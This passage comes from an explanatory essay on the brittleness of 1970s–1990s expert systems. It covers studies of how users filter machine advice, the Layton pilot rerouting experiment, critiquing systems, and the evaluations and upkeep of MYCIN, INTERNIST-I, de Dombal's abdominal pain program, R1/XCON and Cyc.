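| Trusting expert | 7.5 | 1.9 |

The wary beginner catches most of the bad diagnoses, but about seven in ten of her objections are mistaken. The trusting beginner rarely objects and is right little more than half the time when she does, so she would do about as well by accepting everything. Changing a beginner's criterion for objecting only trades accepted bad diagnoses for rejected good ones. The trusting expert, however, catches three times as many bad diagnoses as the trusting beginner and rejects no more of the good ones.

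Which criterion is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If overruling the program means testing the cable for ten minutes before replacing it, 26 needless tests are worth doing to avoid ten wasted afternoons. If it means delaying a drug for a very ill patient, the needless delays may do far too much harm. Catching a wrong diagnosis also doesn't supply the right one, so a technician who correctly refuses to replace the cable still has to find out why the pump is dead.

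Improving the program can make filtering harder, because a smaller share of the user's objections are right. Suppose the program is wrong about only 5 pumps in 100. The wary beginner now catches three or four bad diagnoses and overrules 29 good ones, so only about one in ten of her objections is right. She would probably learn to stop objecting, which is reasonable for most pumps but leaves her unprepared for the five the program gets wrong.

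Woods reports theoretical work, some of it his own with Robert Sorkin, on automatic monitors whose alarms a person has to confirm or dismiss. The person and machine together could do better or worse than the machine alone, depending mainly on how readily the machine raised an alarm and how busy the person was. Even a sensitive monitor's output quickly lost its value if the monitor was biased towards reporting events or towards ignoring them. Woods concludes that users should weigh a machine's output with other evidence, and that designers should stop presenting it as a solution to accept or reject.

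### What can the user go on?

Woods raises, as open questions, two ways a user might catch a mistake. The user might notice that an answer looks odd for this type of problem, or remember that the system usually goes wrong in this situation. Neither would help much with the tripped cut-out, because a broken cable is a plausible diagnosis and a technician learns where the system goes wrong only if someone later finds the true cause and tells her.

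The program's own figures could also mislead the user. MYCIN and related systems often printed several possible conclusions with a number beside each. Woods asks whether the user should treat the conclusion with the highest number as the machine's answer, or a less likely one that would be disastrous to miss. He adds that the methods behind such numbers usually justified only a ranking. A user who sees 0.8 and 0.4 may wrongly assume that the first conclusion is twice as strong as the second.

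She could also work out her own diagnosis first and compare it with the program's. This is probably the safest method, but it gives up much of the saving the program was meant to bring. It also works only if she and the program tend to make different mistakes. Woods compares this to backup equipment, where a second unit of the same design may be less useful than one of a different design. A technician who learned from the specialist who supplied the program's rules may not think of the cut-out either.

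Explanations might have helped, but Woods had met developers of commercial systems who were reluctant to provide them. Some feared that printed rules would help competitors build a similar product. Others worried that a user who learned to diagnose faults from the explanations would leave and start a competing business.

Filtering out bad diagnoses also takes skill, which technicians may lose by using the program, because someone who follows its questions all day gets little practice at deciding what to test. Woods quotes an account of the same problem in the design of integrated circuits. The computer lays out the wiring but leaves five wires unconnected for the engineer to place. Since he doesn't know why the program put everything else where it did, he must think through the whole layout from the beginning. He can at least see that five wires are unconnected, whereas the pump program's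 bad diagnoses look as finished as its good ones.

### Who gets the blame?

Other people influence the user's criterion, because they decide what happens to her if she is wrong. Woods and colleagues mention two incidents in the American navy. In 1987 the frigate *Stark* failed to defend itself against an air attack, and in 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an airliner that its crew had mistaken for an attacker. Woods and colleagues think the navy sent other commanders an unwritten but very clear message by treating the two ships' commanders differently. The message was presumably that holding fire was the worse mistake.

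A technician using an expert system may be in what Woods and colleagues call a responsibility-authority double bind. She is responsible for the outcome but in practice lacks the authority to do what she thinks necessary. The program only gives advice, so she is formally free to reject its answer, but because it has directed the diagnosis, she has little evidence of her own to justify doing so.

Woods expected people in this position either to always reject the machine's answer, finding reasons to call it unreliable, or to never overrule it, because the consequences for them of overruling it wrongly would be too serious. He notes that people who refer a problem to a human specialist generally hand over the responsibility along with the authority. They could not hand responsibility for the pump to an expert system in this way, even if it took over the diagnosis.

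Whatever she does, somebody can fault her afterwards. She can be blamed for not using her own judgement if she replaces a sound cable, or for ignoring expert advice if she refuses to replace a broken one. Woods and colleagues add a less obvious case, in which she rightly suspects the diagnosis but is blamed for failing to find the cut-out. A manager who reviews the job knows how it ended, which she didn't know when she had to decide.

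The table shows why this kind of review is unfair. Every user in it, including the expert, makes both kinds of mistake and would still make them with the best possible criterion. A manager who looks at each failed job separately will find a bad decision every time, even if the technician's policy was the right one for the hundred pumps together.

The same dilemma arose at the nuclear plant that Hirschhorn described in 1993, where staff had to follow written procedures word for word. The operators, mechanics and technicians were licensed, and the authorities could fine them personally for errors. They were responsible if they followed a faulty procedure and the job went badly, but also if they departed from it and their improvisation failed. If they stopped to ask permission every time, the plant's output suffered. Hirschhorn wrote that they felt "accountable for events and actions they can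 neither influence nor control".

So the bind comes from splitting responsibility from authority, not from computers as such, and labelling a program's output "advice" does not remove it. Woods and colleagues describe the research on such splits as limited but consistent, and report that organisations that make them cope badly with events outside their prepared routines. They also cite a principle that Billings proposed in 1991 for aircraft automation, that people who remain responsible for safety must keep effective authority. To apply it to the pump, a company would have to let the technician set the program aside and investigate for herself, and then judge her by what she could have known at the time.

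### Thirty pilots and a poor suggestion

Woods asked in 1985 whether a machine that offered its own solution would broaden people's search for alternatives or narrow it. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested a similar question in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*. They asked 30 airline pilots to reroute a simulated flight around bad weather. The pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown commercially for an average of 9,300 hours.

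Each pilot used one of three versions of a planning tool, with ten pilots per version. All three versions showed the weather on a map and calculated the fuel and flying time for any route.

- In the sketching version, the pilot drew his own route by clicking on one navigation point after another.
- In the on-request version, he could also set limits on turbulence and rain and have the computer find the shortest route within them.
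- The automatic version had both of these tools, but it also displayed a suggested route at the start of each case, chosen to avoid all turbulence and rain.

After training, every pilot worked through the same four flights in the same order. The computer's advice was poor on the third, from Cheyenne to San Antonio. Scattered thunderstorms lay along the way, some reaching 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could not climb above 33,000. Under the strictest weather limits, the computer suggested an eastern route between two large, severe storms. The forecast showed this route as clear, and the computer treated the forecast as fact. But summer storms in Texas are changeable, and these two could have grown and closed the gap. A western route was safer, but the computer would suggest it only if the pilot allowed light turbulence and rain.

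Four of the ten pilots with the automatic version chose the eastern route, as did three of the ten with the on-request version and one of the ten who sketched.

These numbers are small, and Layton and colleagues give no significance test for them. If the version had made no difference, a split at least as uneven as four against one would occur by chance about three times in ten. So the result alone can't establish that the automatic suggestion caused the poor choices. The pilots' actions and comments while they worked are better evidence, because they show how a suggestion could have this effect.

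The pilots with the automatic version did consider alternatives to the computer's route. Nine of the ten worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five who sketched and three with the on-request version, a statistically significant difference. Several rejected the western route solely because the forecast included moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight. That left the computer's route, which they accepted without examining the storms on either side of it as closely.

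One of these pilots compared the computer's route with the original flight plan before he looked at any weather. He sketched a western route, dropped it because of the turbulence and chose the eastern one. In an interview afterwards, he said he preferred the western route. A pilot with the on-request version found similar turbulence on his own western route, changed that stretch to a higher altitude to avoid it, and chose to go west.

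### How a suggestion changes what people look at

On the first flight, from the Portland area to Northbrook, near Chicago, all 30 pilots went north of the storm. Eighteen of the 20 who could get a route from the computer took its suggestion, which passed fairly close to the bad weather. Only two of the ten who sketched their own routes chose that one, and six of the ten kept farther away from the weather. The difference between versions on this flight was far too large to be due to chance.

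Layton and colleagues trace the difference between the pilots to a single decision. A pilot who was sketching a route had to choose the next navigation point, so he enlarged that part of the map. He then saw that the shorter leg ran close to the forecast storm and began to wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the others looked at a finished route on a map of the whole country. The route seemed clear of the storm, so they had no reason to look closer.

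For this reason Layton and colleagues think "overreliance" is too shallow an explanation. In signal detection terms, overreliance means that the user's criterion is too high, so she demands too much evidence before overruling the machine. The Portland flight suggests that the problem is sensitivity, the user's ability to tell good advice from bad. The computer's suggestion affected which evidence the pilots saw, and a pilot who never notices that a route runs close to a storm has no reason to reject it. Telling him to be more sceptical might make him reject more routes without helping him identify the bad ones.

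The researchers had missed this themselves. They had predicted that pilots who received automatic suggestions would think less about the uncertainty of forecasts, but had not noticed that the prediction applied to the Portland flight. They admit that, as designers, they had unintentionally behaved like the pilots in the automatic group.

Drawing a route by hand also had drawbacks. On the second flight, from Oakland to Joliet, the pilots could pass a line of storms to the north or the south. The southern gap looked easier but had headwinds. Four of the ten pilots who sketched their routes went south, and their routes took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three of the ten had never opened the wind display. All ten pilots with the automatic version went north, as did nine of the ten with the on-request version.

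Drawing their own routes also did not keep every pilot out of the gap between the storms on the way to San Antonio. The pilot who chose the gap without a suggestion had picked one navigation point after another, each time moving away from the nearest bad weather, and never compared the eastern and western routes as a whole. Another pilot sketched a route all the way around the eastern side of the storms, which used 24% more fuel than the western one. Layton and colleagues conclude that keeping people involved does not guarantee a good answer or even a satisfactory one.

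The last flight, from Albuquerque to New Orleans, shows a limit of the signal detection account, which assumes that advice is either good or bad. The computer suggested passing north of an isolated storm, which saved three minutes and about 2% of the fuel. But the storm was drifting slowly north, and pilots normally prefer to pass on the upwind side. Seven pilots with the automatic version went north, as did five in each of the other groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Layton and colleagues saw no objective way to decide who was right. When careful experts disagree, a designer can't count a rejected suggestion as either a success or a failure of the filter.

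Before the San Antonio flight, the pilots with automatic suggestions had already seen two sound ones. This may have made them readier to accept the poor one, but the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of the suggestion itself because the order never varied. In ordinary use, people would also see sound suggestions first, because they would soon stop using a tool that was usually wrong at the start.

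*Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, 1997) extends the evidence from pilots to 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground. In both groups, a suggestion that came early in a person's own work could influence how they assessed the situation and judged the alternatives, and a poor suggestion could strongly push them towards a poor decision. Smith describes keeping a person "in the loop" as the typical safeguard for brittle systems, but these results suggest that it works least well when the computer gives its suggestion early in the person's work.

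Layton and colleagues propose having the computer show its best route in each direction, so that the pilot has to look at the weather to choose between them. They warn that he might then consider only those routes and overlook a better one. They also suggest an alert for any route that comes too close to a developing storm. Such an alert could also apply to a route the pilot had drawn himself, in which case the computer would be critiquing his route instead of proposing one.

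### Letting the user answer first

A critiquing system reverses the order of the consultation. The user first proposes a decision, and the system then reviews it against the known circumstances, points out risks and suggests improvements or alternatives (Hagglund, 1993, *Introducing expert critiquing systems*). Medical researchers were already trying this in the early 1980s. Woods cites Miller's ATTENDING, which criticised a physician's plan for managing a patient, and a project in which Langlotz and Shortliffe adapted a consultation program to criticise its users' plans.

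The flight-planning results give a reason to expect this to help, because a user who has to propose an answer must look at the evidence before the computer draws her attention to one solution. The computer can still catch what she misses. On the Oakland flight, a computer critic with access to the wind data could have warned the pilots heading south that they would meet headwinds.

In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) tested a critiquing system for blood laboratories. Before a transfusion, medical technologists may have to identify antibodies in the patient's blood that would attack the donor's blood cells. One group of technologists solved four cases with the system, and a control group solved them without decision support. The group with the system misdiagnosed fewer cases, and a difference that large would arise by chance fewer than five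 times in a million.

This is much firmer statistical evidence than the four pilots against one. But Guerlain and colleagues compared criticism with no help, so their result can't show whether the technologists would have done better or worse with a program that just printed its answer. To find out, researchers would need a third group that received direct advice from the same knowledge base, and some cases that the knowledge base handled badly.

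Those cases matter because a critic has the same gaps as the rules behind it. Suppose the technician finds the fuse whole and proposes that the cable is broken. A critic built from R1, R2 and R3 would raise no objection, and she might take that as agreement. If she proposes a tripped cut-out, the critic might not recognise the term, or might report that the evidence points to the cable at 0.7. She would then have to decide whether to overrule it, as before, but she would already have her own diagnosis and a reason for it.

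A beginner gets less from this arrangement because she may have no diagnosis to propose. If she types in a guess to start the program, its criticism amounts to direct advice.

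## Why had such systems done well in tests, and which ones lasted in use?

Guerlain and colleagues scored the technologists and the program together. The best-known tests of medical expert systems had scored the program alone, on cases somebody had already written up. Several programs did about as well as doctors in these tests, which helps explain why builders were so confident.

### MYCIN against the specialists

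The Stanford group evaluated MYCIN three times. *The Problem of Evaluation*, the group's own account, describes the first two attempts, both on blood infections, as disappointing. Each time, experts reviewed the program's advice on 15 patients and approved of about 75% of it. The group could not tell whether that was a good result, because nobody had measured how often experts approved of one another's advice. The judges also knew they were assessing a computer, and some seemed to hold it to a stricter standard.

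The third evaluation, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), dealt with both problems. A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from patients' charts at a county hospital. A written summary of each case gave the history, examination, laboratory results and course in hospital up to the start of treatment. The researchers ran MYCIN on the summaries and also gave them to five infectious disease specialists at Stanford, a research fellow, a resident (a doctor in training) and a medical student.

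The treatment each patient had actually received counted as a tenth prescription. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a program.

| Prescriber | "Acceptable" ratings, of 80 | Cases in which most judges approved, of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
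| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the five specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Physicians who treated the patient | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN's lead of two ratings over the best specialist is too small to show that it gave better advice. But its advice was as good as the specialists' and much better than the student's.

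According to *The Problem of Evaluation*, two judges picked at random would disagree on about four prescriptions in ten. A later analysis also scored the judges' own prescriptions, and half of the judges scored higher than every original prescriber, including MYCIN. So MYCIN matched a good university department but not the best specialists in the country.

One case suggests why MYCIN did so well. The patient had tuberculous meningitis, and five of the nine human prescribers chose either no drugs or drugs that don't work against tuberculosis. Yu and colleagues mention a subtle clue, a week of headaches and similar symptoms before admission to hospital. A doctor has to think of tuberculosis before this clue means much, whereas MYCIN systematically checked the risk factors for each type of meningitis.

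MYCIN could also give good advice without some findings. In another case, purple spots on the skin were an important sign of one bacterial form of the disease. Even if the physician had overlooked them, the program would have recommended treatment for that form based on the patient's age and spinal fluid results.

### Who had collected the findings?

The hospital's physicians had examined the patients, chosen the tests and kept the charts. Yu and colleagues don't say who summarized the charts or who used the summaries to answer MYCIN's questions. Before the program received a case, other people had decided which findings mattered and which readings to trust.

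The test compared prescribers fairly, since they all worked from the same summaries. But it could not show whether a physician at the bedside would have collected the same findings, or would have understood "compromised host" as MYCIN's builders did. Yu and colleagues thought the program could be valuable to physicians with limited experience of an infection, but these physicians were also the most likely to have trouble collecting the findings and interpreting the program's terms.

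All ten patients also had infectious meningitis. On a ward, somebody must first work out whether a patient with a fever and a headache has meningitis. The test included no patients who only seemed to have it, so it couldn't show what MYCIN would have advised for a patient outside its field.

Yu and colleagues called for further studies in a clinical setting. *The Problem of Evaluation* divides the development of an expert system into nine stages, from the first design to general release. Many systems never got beyond the third, in which the builders run informal test cases. Only a few had reached the fourth, a formal test of the advice. The fifth is a test with the intended users in their own workplace, and "essentially no expert systems" had gone through it.

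A program could therefore match specialists in a published test and still mislead its users. The published tests were part of the fourth stage, while the trouble that Roth and colleagues observed arose in the fifth. MYCIN never went into routine use.

### The cases that INTERNIST-I's test left out

INTERNIST-I, a program from the University of Pittsburgh, covered all of internal medicine instead of one type of infection. It used more than 500 disease profiles rather than rules. Each profile listed the findings that could occur in a disease, how strongly each finding suggested the disease, and how often patients with the disease had that finding. The knowledge base had taken 15 person-years to build.

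The program gave a disease points for every finding it explained, and subtracted points for findings it didn't explain and for expected findings the patient didn't have. It then compared the leading disease with others in the knowledge base that could explain the same findings, and accepted the leader if it was at least 90 points ahead. If the leader had no listed competitor, the program accepted it immediately, however low its score, much as the pump program settled on the cable. It also couldn't withdraw a diagnosis when later evidence contradicted it.

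In *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) tested the program on difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. They reviewed 42 cases and rejected 23 because the knowledge base lacked at least one of each patient's major diagnoses. They disclosed this and argued that such cases would not be a fair test, since the program could not reach a diagnosis that wasn't in its knowledge base.

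Rejecting cases is reasonable if the purpose is to test how the program reasons. But the rejected cases, more than half of the sample, are the ones in which an incomplete knowledge base causes harm.

The other 19 cases contained 43 major diagnoses. The table compares the program with the hospital's clinicians and with the experts who had discussed each case for the journal.

| Result | INTERNIST-I | Hospital clinicians | Expert discussants |
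|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct as the first of several possibilities | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Incorrect diagnoses given | 11 | 13 | 13 |

The program found 25 of the 43 diagnoses, or 58%, and the clinicians found 65%. By a rough calculation, the program would have done much worse without the selection. Miller and colleagues estimated that the knowledge base covered 70% to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. If the program found 58% of those and missed all the others, it would find only 41% to 44% overall. The rejected diagnoses were no rarer or more complex than the rest, so the clinicians would probably have stayed near 65%, and their lead would have grown from 7 percentage points to more than 20.

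Much of the user's work had also been done before the cases were published. Physicians at the Massachusetts General Hospital had gathered the findings, and whoever wrote up a case for the journal knew the outcome, which may have influenced what they included. The findings then had to be entered in the program's vocabulary of about 3,550 terms. In a sample session, the user enters 50 findings that the patient has and 15 that she doesn't before the program asks any questions. The program could not represent time, so all 65 go into one list regardless of timing. The test could not show whether a physician with a new patient would have selected the same findings.

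Miller and colleagues concluded that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use. Its most frequent error was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. For example, one patient had a brain disorder due to liver disease, along with low blood potassium. Low potassium can help bring on this disorder, but the program treated it as a result of the disorder, and so never searched for what had lowered the potassium.

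### Four programs that physicians could buy

By the 1990s, diagnostic programs for general medicine were on sale. *Performance of four computer based diagnostic systems* (1994) tested DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR (which had grown out of INTERNIST-I). Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult cases involving real patients. Each program received the findings in the vocabulary its developer supplied, then produced a ranked list of possible diagnoses, as did the experts. No program was best on every measure.

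Experts had again decided what to mention about each patient. The comparison therefore could not show how the programs would do with a description from a less experienced doctor, who might omit or misname the important finding.

Berner, Jackson and Algina (1996), in *Relationships among performance scores of four diagnostic decision support systems*, returned to the same 105 cases. One of their scores for each case was whether the program's knowledge base contained the diagnosis. This handles gaps better than rejecting the cases, because it separates programs that don't include a disease from those that include it but fail to suggest it.

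Friedman and colleagues (1999) tested the programs together with their users, 216 people at three sites. Equal numbers were faculty physicians, senior residents and final-year medical students. After some training, each person worked through nine cases, listing possible diagnoses first without a program and then with either Iliad or QMR. The correct diagnosis was on 39.5% of the lists made before using the program and on 45.4% of those made afterwards.

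That is a gain of about one case in 17. Some of it may have come from considering each case a second time, because everybody used the program after working alone. A group that reconsidered the same cases without the program would have shown how much. The participants also worked on prepared cases rather than examining patients. Even so, this experiment shows more about the value of such programs than a test of the program alone, because it measures how much the program adds to what its users already know.

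### A program that helped in eight hospitals

The best medical evidence that such systems did not all fail comes from a program that the British surgeon F. T. de Dombal and his colleagues developed to diagnose acute abdominal pain. It was statistical rather than rule-based, and used Bayes' rule and the records of earlier patients to calculate the probability of each cause on its list, given the new patient's findings.

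In the first trial, *Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain* (de Dombal, Leaper and colleagues, 1972) compared the program with the most senior doctor to see each of 304 patients. The program was right in 91.8% of cases and the doctor in 79.6%. This was a harder test than one on ten chosen charts because the researchers did not select the patients and the program made its diagnoses while the patients were under care.

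Later, *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reported a trial in eight centres with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. The doctors made better diagnoses and decisions while the computer was available than before their centre had it. The trial scored what the doctors did with the program's help, so it tested the doctors and the program together. It also involved far more doctors than the program's developers could have coached one by one.

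It is harder to tell what caused the improvement. A statistical program needs the same findings from every patient, so doctors who use it have to record them in a standard way. In an earlier study at the General Infirmary in Leeds, *Diagnosis of acute abdominal pain in the accident and emergency department* (Wilson, Wilson and colleagues, 1977), doctors used a structured case sheet to make their own diagnosis before the computer made one. A sheet like this can remind a junior doctor to ask where the pain started and whether it has moved, even if nobody types the answers into a computer.

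A before-and-after comparison measures the computer's effect together with the effects of everything introduced with it, including any new forms, training and attention from researchers. Adams and colleagues report that the two periods were well matched in types of case and rate of patient arrivals, so a change in the patients is an unlikely explanation. But separating the computer's effect from the form's would have required a third condition, in which doctors used the form without the computer.

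Much of the credit probably belongs to the form. A doctor who fills in the whole sheet has findings that may point to a cause she hadn't considered, however she then interprets them. This makes up for a weakness of backward chaining. The Leeds doctors also made their own diagnosis before the computer's was available, as users of a critiquing system do.

The Leeds study also shows how much depended on keeping to a narrow field. Of 1,537 patients recorded as having acute abdominal pain, Wilson and colleagues excluded 341, more than a fifth, because they had been in pain for over a week, had another condition that explained it, or had no pain when they arrived. In everyday use, a doctor would have to exclude such patients herself, or the program would still assign them a cause from its list.

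### An expert system that needed fifty person-years

R1, later called XCON, is the best-known industrial success. The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) assembled computers to order, typically from about 90 components, and somebody had to check that each order was complete and that the parts would work together. After three failed attempts to automate this job, DEC began building a rule-based system for it in 1978 with John McDermott's group at Carnegie Mellon University. The system took a customer's order, added or replaced parts where necessary, and produced diagrams of how everything fitted together.

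Bobrow and colleagues report that by 1986 the system configured more than 97% of the orders for the VAX-11 family of computers, and that it was quicker and made fewer errors than the previous method. The 97% is the share of orders that it handled, whether or not it configured them correctly.

R1's input was a written order for parts from DEC's own range, and its database described about 4,000 of them. A complete list was possible because DEC decided which parts existed. R1 also didn't depend on anyone's description of a broken machine.

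The rules were much harder to complete than the list of parts. The 1980 prototype had about 750 rules, and the later system had about 3,500. Bobrow and colleagues give a breakdown of 2,500 rules that the developers added:

| Purpose of the new rules | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Major improvements to existing knowledge | just under 40% | 1,000 |
| Minor improvements to the output | 10% | 250 |
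| New types of computer | 35% | 875 |
| New tasks, such as laying out cables | 15% | 375 |

About half of the new rules, some 1,250, improved the system's performance on the job it already had. The prototype had seemed good enough to test, but to do that job properly it needed these additional rules, more than one and a half times as many as it had started with.

The work took more than 50 person-years, which comes to about one new rule per person per week. If it was spread evenly from 1980 to 1986, it needed at least eight people full time. Some of that time went to other tasks, such as rewriting the software to make it faster. The builders had expected rules to make upkeep easy, but Bobrow and colleagues report that it remained expensive, though well worth the money. One reason was that a new rule could interact with old ones, so somebody had to redesign the whole set.

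DEC almost cancelled the project three times. People in the company had expected an expert, and the prototype kept making mistakes. The project survived partly because DEC set up a process for correcting them. A group collected problem reports and sorted them by cause: a faulty part description, a wrong rule, a missing rule, a faulty order or a misunderstanding by the person reporting the problem. For each of the first four causes, a specific person was responsible for getting the right information and changing the system.

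DEC was also likely to find out about mistakes. An order with a missing part delayed the customer's machine, and customers paid only once their machines were working. R1 had no sensors, but people at DEC reported its failures and changed its rules.

Bobrow and colleagues chose R1 as one of three successful projects to draw lessons from. R1 shows that a rule-based system could last, but not how often such systems did.

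### Finding faults in machines

Price (1999), in *Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems*, ranks fault-finding systems among the most successful uses of knowledge-based systems, by both the number built and the money saved. His book teaches readers to build such systems, so he may judge them kindly. But he was writing 12 years after Roth and colleagues published their study of technicians, long enough for companies to drop systems that didn't pay.

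Price writes that builders of these systems weigh the share of faults a system covers against the cost of building it, and that somebody has to keep updating it as the device changes and new faults turn up.

His small demonstration program, for cars that won't start, includes some useful precautions. It first asks the user to try starting the car. If the car starts, the program replies that it is designed only for cars that don't, and gives no diagnosis. When it asks whether the engine turns over, the possible answers include "Yes, but slowly". If it diagnoses a flat battery, it advises the user to recharge the battery and find out why it was flat. Similar advice in the pump program, to find out why the fuse had blown before replacing it, could have saved the technician's second fuse.

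Price points out that replacing a part is a standard test for many devices but seldom an option in medicine. This also makes machines easier to diagnose than patients, because a technician who fits a new part soon finds out whether it has cured the fault.

### What did the lasting systems have in common?

R1 and the abdominal pain program proved useful in ordinary work, while MYCIN and INTERNIST-I remained research programs. The table compares them on four points.

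| | R1/XCON | Abdominal pain program | MYCIN | INTERNIST-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the input | Orders for parts from the company's own range | A standard set of findings, recorded by doctors | A physician's answers to the program's questions | Findings that the user selected and put into the program's terms |
| Stability of the field | Changed with each new computer | Fairly stable | Changed with new drugs and new research | Fairly stable, but too large to cover |
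| Upkeep | Over 50 person-years of development | Mainly more patient records | Frequent changes to the rules | 15 person-years, with at least a quarter of major diagnoses still missing |
| Check on the output | Staff, the factory and the customer | The doctor's own diagnosis and the later course of the illness | The physician, often not a specialist | The physician |

The clearest difference is in the input. R1 and the abdominal pain program received much the same kind of information about every case, which people collected in a standard way before the program ran. MYCIN and INTERNIST-I relied more on the user to interpret a term or decide what to enter.

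It was also easier to check whether the successful systems were right. DEC's factory had to build each configuration, so staff did not have to judge it from the screen alone. An operation or the next few days often show what caused a patient's abdominal pain. *The Problem of Evaluation* points out that a patient with a severe infection may recover on the wrong drug or die on the right one. The outcome is therefore a poor guide to whether MYCIN's advice was sound.

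Stability mattered less than one might expect, since R1 lasted even though DEC's computers changed much faster than the human body. DEC made these changes itself, so it knew when a new model was coming and which parts the model would use, whereas the hospital had no similar notice of a new disease.

These comparisons can suggest explanations but can't prove them, because the four systems differ in many ways and one of the two successes used statistics instead of rules. MYCIN might also have done well in ordinary use if hospitals had been able to install it.

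### Systems that stopped for other reasons

An expert system could be abandoned for reasons other than brittleness. In *Expert Systems – From Promises to Prospects* (1994), Charles Church describes his attempts to make such systems work commercially, first at British Telecom and later at a management consultancy and at Hitachi. He investigated 14 kinds of work, including insurance underwriting, tax planning and the repair of electronic equipment. Some of the investigations led to systems that companies used, but many others ended because a sponsor withdrew or because no feasible system could be built. If a sponsor withdrew before anyone used the program, we can't infer from the project's end how the program would have handled an unusual case.

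Church concluded that the "grand promise" of expert systems had settled into a respectable niche market, and noted that mainstream computing had absorbed much of the technology. This makes it hard to count the systems that lasted, because rules built into an ordinary business program would no longer appear on a list of expert systems, even if they worked well.

A system could also fail in use because it was slow, even if its advice was correct. The first version of the Dipmeter Advisor was meant to help specialists interpret measurements from oil wells, but it was so slow that it delayed them. Its developers replaced it with a new version in 1983. Bobrow and colleagues remark that a system that slows an expert down has only negative value.

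Brittleness and cost are harder to separate, because repairing a brittle system costs money. Suppose a factory stops using the pump program and records the reason as "too expensive to maintain". The factory may have bought new pumps and decided not to pay for new rules, although the program had always been right about the old ones. Or the technicians may have kept finding causes missing from its rules, such as the cut-out, until the manager stopped paying to add them. Only a record of the program's mistakes would show which happened.

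Programs with the same number of gaps can also succeed at one company and fail at another, because a company has to use its program enough to justify filling them. DEC could justify more than 50 person-years of work on R1 because it handled almost every order in a major line of computers. A factory with 100 pump failures a year could not justify nearly that much work, even if its program had fewer gaps to fill.

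## Was the cause too little knowledge, the wrong kind, or rules as such?

A manager deciding whether to pay for more pump rules would want to know whether they would help, and researchers disagreed about this. Some thought expert systems held too little everyday knowledge. Others blamed the kind of knowledge they held, or the practice of deciding what knowledge to include before the program was put to use. A few doubted that anyone could write expertise down as rules.

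Most of these explanations led someone to build a remedy, and how well it worked is evidence about whether the explanation was right. The evidence is only indirect, because a remedy can help for reasons its inventor didn't have in mind, and a sound idea can fail because it costs too much to carry out.

### Would common sense have helped?

Lenat and colleagues based their case for Cyc on how people cope with surprises. When their specialised knowledge runs out, people fall back on more general, less powerful knowledge. Some of it is in encyclopedias, and some is what encyclopedia writers assume their readers already know, such as the fact that an object can't be in two places at once. People also borrow from unrelated fields by analogy. A doctor who has run out of ideas might think of an illness as an invading army and look for a way to contain it. Expert systems had nothing to fall back on,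 so in 1984 Lenat's group began building a store of general knowledge for them.

This explanation fits several of the failures described earlier. A program with general knowledge about pregnancy would not have accepted amniotic fluid as a site of infection in a man. One with general knowledge about machines might have checked that the pump was switched on before interpreting a voltage of zero. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a later paper on Cyc, uses the example of a program for skin diseases. Its rules are useless outside that field, and it lacks even the rule that inanimate objects don't get diseases. The paper concludes that the brittleness of expert systems is "mainly due to a lack of common sense".

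Lenat and colleagues also expected the store to make new knowledge easier to add. Builders of expert systems already saved time by copying an old rule and editing it, and a larger store would offer more rules to copy. If Cyc held a rule about sending infiltrators to weaken an enemy from within, and the analogy between medicine and war, it could report that medicine had no matching rule and draft one. Lenat (1995) recalled that once enough knowledge had been entered by hand, the program was supposed to gather more by reading and machine learning, starting in the mid-1990s. He wrote that he and Mary Shepherd had begun "knowing we had little chance of success" but saw no alternative.

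Entering the first part by hand was slow, partly because ordinary sentences leave so much out. Lenat's group found six possible meanings in the statement that grebes have small wings. For example, the wings could be small compared with a metre rule, with the grebe's other parts or with the wings of other water birds. In the article they were working from, the statement meant that grebes have smaller wings for their body size than is typical of water birds.

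According to Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Cyc never reached the critical mass. Liu estimates that it ended up with about 30 million assertions and took $200 million and 2,000 person-years, about 40 times the work that went into R1. Cycorp's own account, *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021), is much more favorable. Cycorp says that Cyc avoids machine learning's need for large amounts of data and can explain its results.

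These accounts are hard to choose between because so little independent testing exists. *Commonsense Reasoning, Commonsense Knowledge, and The SP Theory of Intelligence* (2016) quotes a complaint by Davis and Marcus that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do. Press reports describe some practical uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that a company called Lucid was using Cyc to help the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies. Doctors could type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window". But Lucid had to add new information to Cyc, so Cyc's general knowledge did not remove the need for specialised knowledge. Testing Lenat's explanation would require running the same expert system with and without Cyc on cases its designers had not foreseen.

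Brachman and Levesque doubt that such a store would be enough, however large it grew. By 2019, Cyc contained over 1,100 specialised reasoning procedures as well as facts. Brachman and Levesque still compare programs of this type to calculators, because the user chooses the question and the relevant facts, and the program works out what follows. People use common sense without being prompted, typically when something unusual interrupts a routine.

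In the start-button case, a store of general knowledge might well have included the fact that a machine has to be on before it can run. To help the technician, the program would have had to apply that fact when she let go of the button, but it received only the word "zero", an ordinary answer to its question.

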